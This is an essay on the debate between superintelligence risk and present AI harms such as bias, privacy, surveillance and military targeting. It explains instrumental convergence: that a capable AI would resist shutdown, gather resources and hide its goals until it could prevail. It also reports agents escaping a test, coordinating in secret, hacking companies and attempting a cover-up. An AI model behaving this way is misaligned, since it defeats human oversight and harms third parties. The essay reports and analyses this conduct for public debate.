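# Superintelligence Risk and Near-Term Harms in the Ethical Debate about AI

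## The two kinds of concern and how they came to be set against each other

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what to worry about first. Some give priority to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of thought, because they think humans could lose control of it. Others give priority to harms that AI causes now or will soon cause, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy, misinformation and lost jobs. These are usually called near-term harms. Many researchers care about both, and part of the dispute is whether anyone has to choose. Since 2023 the two sides have argued in open letters, around an international summit and in the press, and the most common charge is that one concern draws attention away from the other.

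### Superintelligence and existential risk

IEEE's *Hyper Intelligence* explains that the words "virtually all" in the definition of superintelligence exclude systems that outperform people only in a bounded set of tasks. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess. The definition concerns performance alone, so a machine could meet it without being conscious or resembling a human mind.

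An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Extinction alone is a poor definition for two reasons. First, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe would be dying out early. Second, an existential catastrophe could leave billions of people alive, for example if machines, or a few people controlling them, permanently ruled everyone else.

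Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, gives three premises for expecting a loss of control: it is possible to build a machine vastly better than humans at the skills needed to take over the world; developers could do so before very long; and unless they take great care, the machine may pursue goals that conflict with human welfare. Two ideas support the last premise. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a more intelligent system need not be more benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain intermediate goals serve almost any final goal. A system cannot finish any task once someone switches it off, so a sufficiently capable system would have a reason to prevent that. It would have similar reasons to acquire resources, protect its final goal from alteration,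 and hide any conflict with its developers until it was strong enough to prevail. If it hid such a conflict, good behaviour during testing would prove little. Häggström concedes that none of this is as certain as a theorem.

### Algorithmic bias and privacy harm

Algorithmic bias occurs when an automated system systematically produces worse errors or outcomes for some groups of people than for others. Suppose the police use a face-recognition camera at a station entrance to compare every face with a list of wanted people, and 100,000 people walk past, none of them on the list. The false-match rate is the share of people not on the list whom the system wrongly matches to someone on it. Suppose this rate is ten times higher for group B than for group A.

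| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People walking past | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| False-match rate | 0.1% | 1% | 0.19% |
| False matches | 90 | 100 | 190 |

Group B makes up a tenth of the crowd but more than half of the people the system wrongly flags. The vendor could still accurately advertise an overall false-match rate below 0.2%. Nobody would notice the gap without calculating each group's rate separately.

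Bias can also arise when software works as designed. If a lender's program scores applicants by postcode, and postcode correlates with ethnicity, one ethnic group will get worse terms even though nobody entered ethnicity into the program.

People suffer privacy harm when others collect, infer, expose or use information about them in ways they did not agree to and cannot control. This harm can persist after the bias is gone. Even if the camera's false-match rate fell to zero for both groups, the police might still have a record of where many thousands of people were that morning. Better accuracy could make the harm worse, because a record that identifies people reliably is more useful for tracking them. Language models can also harm privacy. Developers train them on vast amounts of web text, some of it personal, and a model may reproduce private details or help someone infer them from ordinary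 posts.

### Where the two strands began

The older concern goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He opened the paper by claiming that the survival of humanity depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He acknowledged the danger in a proviso, writing that the machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

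The philosopher Nick Bostrom made that proviso the subject of a book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014). Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would be difficult to control and could take over the world to accomplish its goals, and he discussed strategies for building one that would benefit humanity. The best-known illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, which destroys humanity without malice because people and everything they depend on are raw material. In a review titled *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Brundage wrote that Bill Gates and Elon Musk had both recommended the book. Brundage also complained that people widely misdescribed Bostrom's ideas.

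The other strand grew out of tests on products already for sale. For *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled them by gender and skin type, and ran them through commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender. The programs were right roughly 88% to 94% of the time overall, but these averages concealed a failure concentrated in one group. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never rose above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. These figures are for guessing gender and do not show how often face recognition systems, such as those used by police, match a face to the wrong person.

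Gebru also wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) with the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major and the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell. The paper criticized the race to build ever larger language models. It argued that training such models is expensive and harms the environment, and that text gathered from the web over-represents dominant groups and carries their prejudices, in collections too large to document properly. The title refers to a further argument, that a language model strings together likely sequences of words without reference to meaning, and readers wrongly suppose that somebody means the fluent text it produces. Gebru and Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team at the time. Both lost their posts in the dispute that followed, though Google maintained that Gebru had resigned.

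### Why the usual names fit badly

Each kind of concern now has a research community. AI ethics focuses on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of deployed systems. AI safety focuses on making AI reliable and controllable, and superintelligence is one of the problems it covers. These names are convenient, but critics have objected to both.

"Near-term" suggests harms that are about to begin and will soon pass, but many of them have occurred for years, and Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, expect bias and discrimination to last for the foreseeable future. They add that the label can belittle people who work on such problems by implying that they are short-sighted, while "long-term" flatters the other side. "Long-term" also fits less well as forecasts have shortened. In the most ambitious forecast of 2020, the researcher Ajeya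 Cotra put the median date for transformative AI three decades away. Häggström notes that by 2024 estimates were often under ten years, and he proposed abandoning both labels.

The words "ethics" and "safety" do not clearly separate the two camps. A duty to protect future generations is an ethical position, so "ethics" also covers concern about superintelligence. Reserving "safety" for extinction risk wrongly implies that someone the police arrest after a false facial recognition match does not have a safety problem. It also misdescribes safety researchers, who publish on the everyday reliability of AI as well as on superintelligence.

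Bristow and colleagues dispute two stereotypes: that ethics people see social problems and dismiss claims about AI's power as hype, and that safety people see a technical problem and believe the hype. The real differences, on their account, are narrower. Safety researchers tend to think that uncontrollable AI will eventually be possible, whereas ethics researchers tend to consider it negligibly likely in the foreseeable future. Safety researchers also lean towards counting the interests of the greatest number of people, including those not yet born, while ethics researchers lean towards putting those who carry the heaviest burdens first. A commentator whose post the technology site OODA Loop republished objected that the word "schism" implies a single community that later broke apart, when no such community had existed.

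### From the pause letter to the call for a prohibition

The AI ethics and AI safety communities were on poor terms before most of the public had heard of either. Häggström recalls a November 2022 talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun a year's work on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson reported that the two groups despised each other, though months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant nearly the same thing.

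The quarrel became widely visible with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March and public by the 28th. It came from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded to steer technology away from extreme large-scale risks. More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not comply. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols. The signatories also wanted new regulators, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm caused by AI. They warned of propaganda and untruth, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control of civilisation.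 They did not mention bias or privacy. They cited Bostrom's book and "Stochastic Parrots" together in a footnote supporting the claim of profound risk.

Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell did not welcome the citation. DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru had founded after leaving Google, published their reply on 31 March. They agreed with some of the recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed in 2021. But they accused the signatories of steering discussion towards imaginary "powerful digital minds" to serve longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and damages the information people rely on, and the concentration of power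 in a few hands. This claim was too strong, since the signatories had asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda. The four wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and be accountable for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected, such as gig workers and immigrants facing automated border controls, to have a say. They too avoided the words "bias" and "privacy", although their complaints about oppression and data theft partly cover those subjects.

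Their reply contained an early form of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to near-term harms or action on them. Mitchell made the point more personally in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* declared in a single sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field. So did Marian Rogers Croak, who ran Google's centre for responsible AI, a post that would usually be placed on the ethics side. The statement did not call for a pause, law or budget, and it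 named no near-term harm. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), but he too left out bias and privacy. Häggström writes that complaints about distraction multiplied after the two letters, including one in a *Nature* editorial.

Governments entered the argument in November 2023, when Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the Monday before it opened, more than 100 civil society organisations protested in a letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated the letter with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories called the summit a closed event "overly focused on speculation" about remote existential risks, and said the companies building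 the most advanced systems were also seeking to shape the rules. The harms they named were dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans, biometric surveillance, discredited predictive policing, and the squeezing out of artists and small businesses. They asked for the communities most exposed to have an equal say. They wrote that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks, which they did not dismiss.

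The declaration that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union then agreed supports part of this complaint. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection among issues it calls "critically important", but its agenda for action concerns "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and certain specialised systems of comparable danger. The governments undertook to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks from frontier AI and to develop policies proportionate to them. They singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, along with problems of control. The text does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", and its strongest term is "catastrophic". The protesters, who wrote before the declaration was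 published, described its agenda more accurately than its wording.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than a six-month pause and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. According to Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a later web version of the institute's announcement, the prohibition would remain until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Bengio and Hinton signed again, this time alongside the right-wing media figure Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures. It defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than greatly exceeding them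 at virtually all.

The one-sentence demand doesn't mention any specific harm, but in its announcement the institute warned that people could lose their economic footing, their civil liberties, their dignity and their control over machines. It also warned of dangers to national security and possibly extinction. The list leaves out bias and misinformation, and it includes privacy only if privacy is counted as a civil liberty. Some signatories were concerned about near-term harms, however. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objected to AI that would "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising.

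The dispute reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He warned in a post that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and the post passed 150 million views within days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026).

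## Arguments for putting near-term harms first

Within days of Coxon's post, critics were arguing that the press was focusing on the wrong emergency. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, agreed with part of it in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). But he wrote that AI was already doing harm and that a constant focus on the end of the world had made the situation worse. The arguments for putting near-term harms first concern evidence, justice, attention and corporate interest. If one fails, the others can still hold, and none requires superintelligence to be impossible.

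### Documented harms and speculative ones

The argument from evidence holds that people should direct scarce effort first to problems they can show to be real and know how to reduce, and that near-term harms meet this test while a catastrophe caused by superintelligence does not. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, made this case in reply to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and their two colleagues, a group of three Montreal academics and a vice president at Google, thought extinction by a rogue superintelligence possible but extremely unlikely. They argued that unknowns multiply the further ahead anyone forecasts, so regulators do better to tackle harms that researchers have already studied, such as the use of face recognition to track people.

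An American lawsuit against Workday, which sells hiring software, illustrates the kind of evidence available on near-term harms. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. He sued, alleging that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let the age claim proceed as a nationwide action that other rejected applicants aged 40 or over could join. Workday denies discriminating.

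The privacy case concerns Clearview AI, which copied billions of photographs of people's faces from the web without their consent and sold police forces a tool for searching them. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement. Clearview could not afford a large payout, so the people whose faces it had copied instead received a claim on 23% of the company, which will be worth more if its surveillance business prospers.

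Both cases have identifiable victims, yet neither judge ruled that the company had broken the law. One difficulty, the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa explains in the Harvard Gazette's *Where better than universities?* (2026), is that courts want to know who caused a harm, and an opaque system can hide that. An audit such as *Gender Shades* can show that a program makes more errors for one group, but proving that a program wronged a particular job applicant is much harder.

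Defenders of this argument also distrust the numbers that people attach to extinction. A coin's 50% chance of landing heads summarises many tosses, but the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger was judging something that has never happened when he put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp call such estimates false precision. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz similarly wrote in his newsletter Big Technology in September 2026 that adding a percentage makes guesswork look like mathematics. But without a way to calculate the probability, nobody can show that it is negligible either, and Richards and his co-authors had no calculation behind "extremely unlikely".

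They reasoned that machines depend on people to mine metals, build chip factories and run power stations, so a superintelligence would have a motive to preserve humanity until someone had automated all of that. They also wrote that robotics was advancing much more slowly than software, and that each step towards a fully automated economy would be a checkpoint at which people could intervene. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, doubt that such checkpoints would help once a superintelligence existed. By definition it would excel at planning and persuasion, so it could make money on financial markets and manipulate people into giving it what it lacked. They add that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly. If so, a response that waited for documented victims would come too late.

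The second premise has also needed qualifying since July 2026. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, programs that pursue a task on their own, escaped the company's control during a test. They used secret message boards they had built to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a technology company, and an attempted cover-up. Anthropic then disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had hacked one. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, felt that it was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Others will find that figure as hard to check as Hubinger's. But the incidents had identifiable victims, and they are good evidence that developers can lose control of systems far short of superintelligence. We can still only infer whether a much more capable system would do worse.

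### What the people already harmed can demand

Near-term harms fall unevenly. In Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Gebru described how AI entrenches inequality, partly because developers train it on an internet that "represents hegemonic views". In taz's *KI-Forscherin Theresa Züger*, Theresa Züger, who leads research on AI and social values at a Berlin institute, pointed to the miserably paid workers who help train the models and to sexualised AI images, which she regards as a form of violence. The people harmed had little say in whether these systems were built. According to the argument from justice, they have rights against this treatment, a benefit to somebody else does not cancel a violation of those rights, and making them wait for redress wrongs them again.

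Müller and Spielkamp give the fullest version of the argument. They criticize the use of expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the possible outcomes. Suppose a policy has one chance in a million of preventing human extinction, and that 10 quadrillion people would live in the future if humanity survived. Its expected value is 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. A policy certain to protect a million people from discrimination could never outrank it. If the future is infinitely valuable, any probability above zero of saving it gives an infinite expected value. Richards and his co-authors compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God.

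Müller and Spielkamp object that the longtermists' arithmetic has no place for dignity or autonomy, which cannot be quantified, and so favours one school of ethics while appearing neutral. They do not deny that future people matter. They accept that work on present accountability and work on long-term safety could inform each other, but think this stops once one side treats existential risk as categorically more important, because no present harm can then compare. They also suspect that longtermists neglect dangers with complicated causes. For example, human rights violations could erode democracy, and a weakened democracy could fail to coordinate against a real existential threat. This route to catastrophe resembles what other writers call accumulative risk. Müller and Spielkamp admit that showing how far longtermists overlook it would take empirical research.

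Delay makes the injustice worse, because American law mostly takes effect after the damage is done. Ajunwa wants regulation in place before people need it. Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made a similar complaint in Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026). Meta had agreed to pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion over claims that it knowingly designed addictive products that harmed children. Kak called this the least the company could do and said nobody should rely on fines or litigation once the harm has happened. That case concerned social media, but Mobley's has also been slow. He sued in 2023, and more than two years later the court had still not decided whether Workday's software was biased.

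Someone who puts superintelligence first can answer that if it killed everyone, it would also violate the rights of the powerless, including job applicants and data workers. And if Coxon is right that this could happen by the end of the decade, most of the victims would be people alive today, so the case for preventing it does not depend on quadrillions of future lives. The objection to multiplying small probabilities by vast populations is a good one against longtermism, but it does not apply to people who think the danger is likely and close.

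The remaining argument is that wrongdoers must make amends to the people they have wronged. A company that has discriminated against applicants must put that right, and it cannot do so by funding research into the control of future machines. The argument gives much less guidance to a philanthropist or a graduate student who has harmed nobody and is choosing a problem to work on.

### Limited attention

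The distraction hypothesis assumes that resources and attention are limited. As Richards and his co-authors put it, governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can consider only so many risks, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about where to direct their attention. Making extinction a global priority therefore takes resources from other issues, and they list privacy, biased decisions, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on workers among those likely to lose out. Richards gives the example of a meeting from which a politician will remember only a few points about AI. If extinction is one of them, it might take the place of a warning against using biased models to decide on mortgages.

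They also argued that, even without scarcity, a rule designed for one danger can obstruct work on another. Limits on the open release of AI models make sense to someone who fears an autonomous system beyond human control, but they could also make AI less transparent and help a few companies to monopolise it. The four thought some research on existential risk was useful and did not ask for such research to stop. They objected only to ranking the danger with pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

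According to Swoboda and colleagues, a June 2023 *Nature* editorial argued that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other to develop AI, which benefits technology companies and weakens calls for regulation. The editorial also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. In a 2024 essay, the philosopher David Thorstad added that politicians can use existential risk to draw attention away from their own failure to deal with present problems.

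Swoboda and his co-authors reconstructed this argument as a claim that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, helps executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation, leads companies to talk about future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. To test the argument, they asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

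Seven philosophers and social scientists found claims that superintelligence risk distracts from near-term harms "largely unsupported". Funding for generative AI had grown almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they argued that ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear. They also argued that executives were prominent in policy debates because they were rich and powerful, as tobacco and energy executives had been, and those industries usually played risks down. Companies and politicians still responded to present problems. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, the company's chief executive called them unacceptable and the company withdrew the feature. That year California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. The researchers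 allowed that some trade-offs are real, since cleaning bias out of a training dataset, for instance, may do nothing to prevent extinction.

Their analysis is the most careful reply available, but it has limits. It relies on examples where it needs counts, its evidence stops in 2024, and one of its seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence. They also cite signs that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while interest in existential risk was rising. That rules out a collapse but not distraction, because interest in ethics might have grown faster without the attention to existential risk.

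Critics have since updated the argument. Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing of the September warnings suspicious, because they came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, wrote in December about the United States' rush to regulate the most advanced models. They accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but point out that Congress never dealt with the data brokers, cloud services and corporate surveillance those companies depend on. Each quick fix, they argue, adds to this "regulatory debt". This is the most defensible version of the argument about law, because it holds even if the frontier danger is real.

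"Distraction" covers at least four factual claims, and one could be true while another is false.

| What talk of extinction is supposed to reduce | Evidence that would test the claim |
|---|---|
| Public concern about near-term harms | A survey experiment that shows some people a text about extinction and others a different text, then asks both groups how much they worry about bias or privacy |
| News space for near-term harms | Counts of stories about each harm before, during and after a surge of extinction coverage, along with counts of whom journalists quote |
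| Research effort on near-term harms | Publications, grants and jobs in each field over time, and records of researchers or funders who switched |
| Laws against near-term harms | Bills that legislators passed or dropped, enforcement cases, and agency budgets |

Story counts alone can't show whether talk of extinction reduces news coverage of bias. Suppose newspapers run 1,000 stories about AI in one year, 400 of them about bias, and 2,000 the next year, 500 of them about bias. Bias has fallen from 40% of the coverage to 25%, yet there are 100 more stories about it. A critic could cite the share and a defender the total, but neither figure shows how many stories about bias would have appeared without the talk of extinction. For public concern, experiments can make that comparison by assigning participants at random, and researchers in Zurich have done so. Nobody can rerun 2023 without the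 pause letter, so evidence about the effects on news, research and law will always be weaker.

Stories about extinction could change which experts the public trusts, even if the number of stories about bias stays the same. In Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Bender laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The essay's example is a BBC interview in which Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" and the presenter replied only "Wow. Oh my god." Critics of the industry, by contrast, go into what Bender calls the "sceptics box".

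### A changing list of real harms

Any count of near-term harms depends on which harms are included, and the examples have changed over time. In 2023 Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch named misinformation, biased training data and outputs, and the erosion of privacy. Richards and his co-authors had a longer list that already included military misuse, but they thought AI's carbon emissions were minuscule compared with those of computing as a whole.

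By autumn 2026, data centres and war had become leading examples of near-term harm. Lennard accuses the industry of asking the public to ignore "data centers and AI war machines". Gebru, who is known for measuring bias, spoke at length about the environmental harm from data centres in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, a podcast with Gil Duran (2026). The risks listed in the Prospect essay begin with AI-generated junk, stolen intellectual property, energy-hungry data centres and the hidden human toll of preparing data, and algorithmic bias is not among them.

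The gravest of the new examples is a missile attack on a school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, which killed 156 people. Common Dreams' *Apologies to Caligula*, an opinion column, cites a Bloomberg investigation that found the Pentagon's over-reliance on Maven, Palantir's AI targeting system, was a major factor, along with outdated intelligence about the site. Planners were trying to identify about 1,000 targets in the first hours of the war and had little time to check them. People ordered the strike, and the fault lay partly in how much they trusted the software, although critics often classify such cases under autonomous weapons.

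Critics still raise bias. According to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru told CNN that talk of hypothetical autonomous machines and geopolitical rivalry pushes algorithmic discrimination into the background. A few articles also cannot establish a trend. But the shift to other harms matters for testing the distraction hypothesis. Critics now have deaths in war and polluted water to talk about, so a researcher who tracked only bias and privacy could find a decline in attention that came from critics changing the subject. The mass opposition to data centres that Lennard herself describes also fits the hypothesis poorly, because it grew during years of warnings about extinction.

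### Who gains from talk of superintelligence

Gebru thinks the distraction is deliberate, and told *Wired* that the talk of doom is "meant to distract us". Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) recommend the interview to anxious readers in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, and call the prospect of an AI apocalypse "the narrative of Big Tech". They argue that people who fear superintelligence and people who long for it both believe that its arrival is inevitable and that it will be autonomous and powerful. On this argument, if companies profit from that belief, the public should discount the companies' claims about superintelligence and look at what their products do now.

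The alleged profit takes several forms, and the evidence for each is different. One is advertising. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour reasons that a technology powerful enough to destroy humanity is also worth a massive share of society's resources, and he adds that years of such warnings haven't hurt business. Bender traces the habit to the beginning of the field. Her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the term as a marketing device even in the 1950s, when John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a name that would appeal to funders of a summer project.

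Kantrowitz replied that the warnings would be "a massive failure" as marketing. AI is unpopular in the United States, and politicians seized on statements by Anthropic's researchers to call for hearings and pauses. A pause would hurt companies that need rapid growth to justify their valuations and go public. Even Lennard noted that AI stocks had fallen during the alarm. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November, after Meta's chief AI officer warned that humanity could lose control of superintelligence, congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

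Seymour and Kantrowitz may each be partly right, because a warning can impress investors and alarm legislators at the same time. But Seymour's observation shows at most that the warnings did little damage, not that they raised sales. Speakers' motives also differ. Hinton left Google to speak freely. Kantrowitz points out that whistleblowers can gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs, but adds that this does not invalidate what they say. Executives' interest in a claim is likewise a reason to check it, but does not make it false.

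Critics also argue that talk of superintelligence helps companies escape blame. Bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026) argues that words such as "superintelligence" and "rogue model" shift agency from the companies that build software to the software itself. Züger similarly argues that saying AI is moving too fast presents it as a force of nature, when people in companies are deciding what to release. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, can be described as "agents escaped" or as "OpenAI's software broke into another company's website", but only the second description indicates who might be legally liable.

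A person can, however, believe that the agents were out of control and still hold OpenAI responsible for letting that happen, just as a dog's owner is responsible if the dog slips its lead and bites someone. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, takes this view of the hacks. In WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), she said that laws against hacking, deceptive practices and defective products all apply to AI companies.

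The best-supported part of the corporate-interest argument concerns who writes the rules. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies announced voluntary safety standards at the White House. Trump described them as morally but not legally binding. Two days later, Gebru told Amy Goodman (2026) in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that executives such as Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were marketing unreliable systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" while lobbying to police themselves and so avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself.

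Past proposals support her point about self-regulation. Khan writes in *Slippery slop* that Amodei combined warnings that AI could end humanity with a proposal that the companies police themselves, helped by an antitrust exemption that would let them agree to slow down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modelled on the American stockbrokers' self-regulator, and Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Altman and Musk praised the idea. Müller and Spielkamp argue that this kind of danger suits the companies because it doesn't threaten their business today. If AI stays under control, profits are safe, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. This argument overlooks Kantrowitz's point that the warnings might provoke pauses and bans.

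Swoboda and his co-authors reply that industries lobby for self-regulation regardless of what the public fears, and that the fear of extinction strengthens the case for binding rules. Khan's own position supports them. She wants mandatory testing of advanced systems, independent supervision and the break-up of the largest companies, which would apply to a system that might escape control as well as to one that discriminates. Someone can therefore share Gebru's distrust of the companies and still think that superintelligence is the more urgent danger.

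## Arguments for putting superintelligence first

People who put superintelligence first rarely deny that AI already does harm. They argue that losing control of a superintelligence would be so much worse that preventing it should come first, even if the chance is small. They add that nobody could undo it, so precautions have to be ready before the danger is visible.

### Probability times loss

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that a superintelligence will kill all eight billion people now alive. The expected loss is 1% of eight billion, or 80 million deaths. About 60 million people die from all causes in a normal year. The actual result would be either no deaths or eight billion, but the expected loss lets us compare this risk with a harm that is certain.

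The answer depends heavily on the probability assumed. If it is 0.001%, or one in 100,000, the expected loss falls to 80,000 deaths, roughly as many as snakebites cause in a year. That is a serious problem, but few people would call it humanity's most urgent.

This version of the argument counts only people who are already alive, so it doesn't depend on longtermism. Someone who thinks we owe nothing to people who may never be born can accept every step.

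The other version also counts future generations. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom assumed the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, which allows at least 10 quadrillion lives of normal length. By that count, even the 0.001% chance means an expected loss of 100 billion lives. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million people.

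Neither total accounts for whether a harm can be reversed. A court could at least award a share of Clearview to the people whose faces it had copied, and Google could withdraw Gemini's inaccurate pictures. *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment*, an opinion column in Common Dreams, says existential harms "cannot be paid for after the fact". Nor could anyone learn from them. Engineers made flying safe largely by investigating crashes, but an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to investigate it. Some near-term harms are just as final for their victims, such as the 156 people who died in Minab, but other people can still find out what went wrong there and change how armies use targeting software.

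If there is no second attempt, precautions have to be in place before superintelligence arrives. New institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), superintelligence would not necessarily speed up those negotiations. Politicians and chief executives also serve for years, so many of the people in charge when superintelligence arrives will have taken office well before then. Bengio told New Humanist that people had decades to respond to climate change but may not get as long with AI.

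Superintelligence could follow human-level AI with very little warning. In a survey of AI experts from 2012 and 2013, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the median respondent gave a 10% chance that this would happen within two years and a 75% chance that it would happen within thirty. If it happened within two years, a government that waited for human-level AI before negotiating would probably be too late.

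### What an extra unit of effort achieves

A problem's priority depends on how much an extra pound or an extra year of work would reduce the expected loss, not on its size alone. The heat death of the universe will destroy everything, but money spent trying to prevent it would be wasted. Effective altruists, who try to calculate how to do the most good, therefore multiply a problem's size by its tractability (how much of the problem more work would solve) and its neglectedness (how little work it already gets). Neglectedness matters because the first people in a field usually take the easiest and most valuable tasks, so the thousandth researcher adds less than the tenth.

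Suppose a donor has $10 million to spend either on research into controlling superintelligence or on correcting hospital software that misses a fatal illness in one ethnic group.

| Use of the money | What it changes | Expected lives saved among people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| Control research, if it helps a little | Risk of extinction falls from 1% to 0.9999% | 8,000 |
| Control research, if it hardly helps | Risk of extinction falls from 1% to 0.9999999% | 8 |
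| Correcting the hospital software | 500 patients live who would have died | 500 |

The risk starts at 1% in both of the first two rows, yet one use of the money does far more good than the hospital software and the other does far less. Nobody can say with much confidence which row describes a real research grant. Counting future generations would hide this problem, because the 8 lives would become 10 million and the donor would no longer need to ask whether the research was any good.

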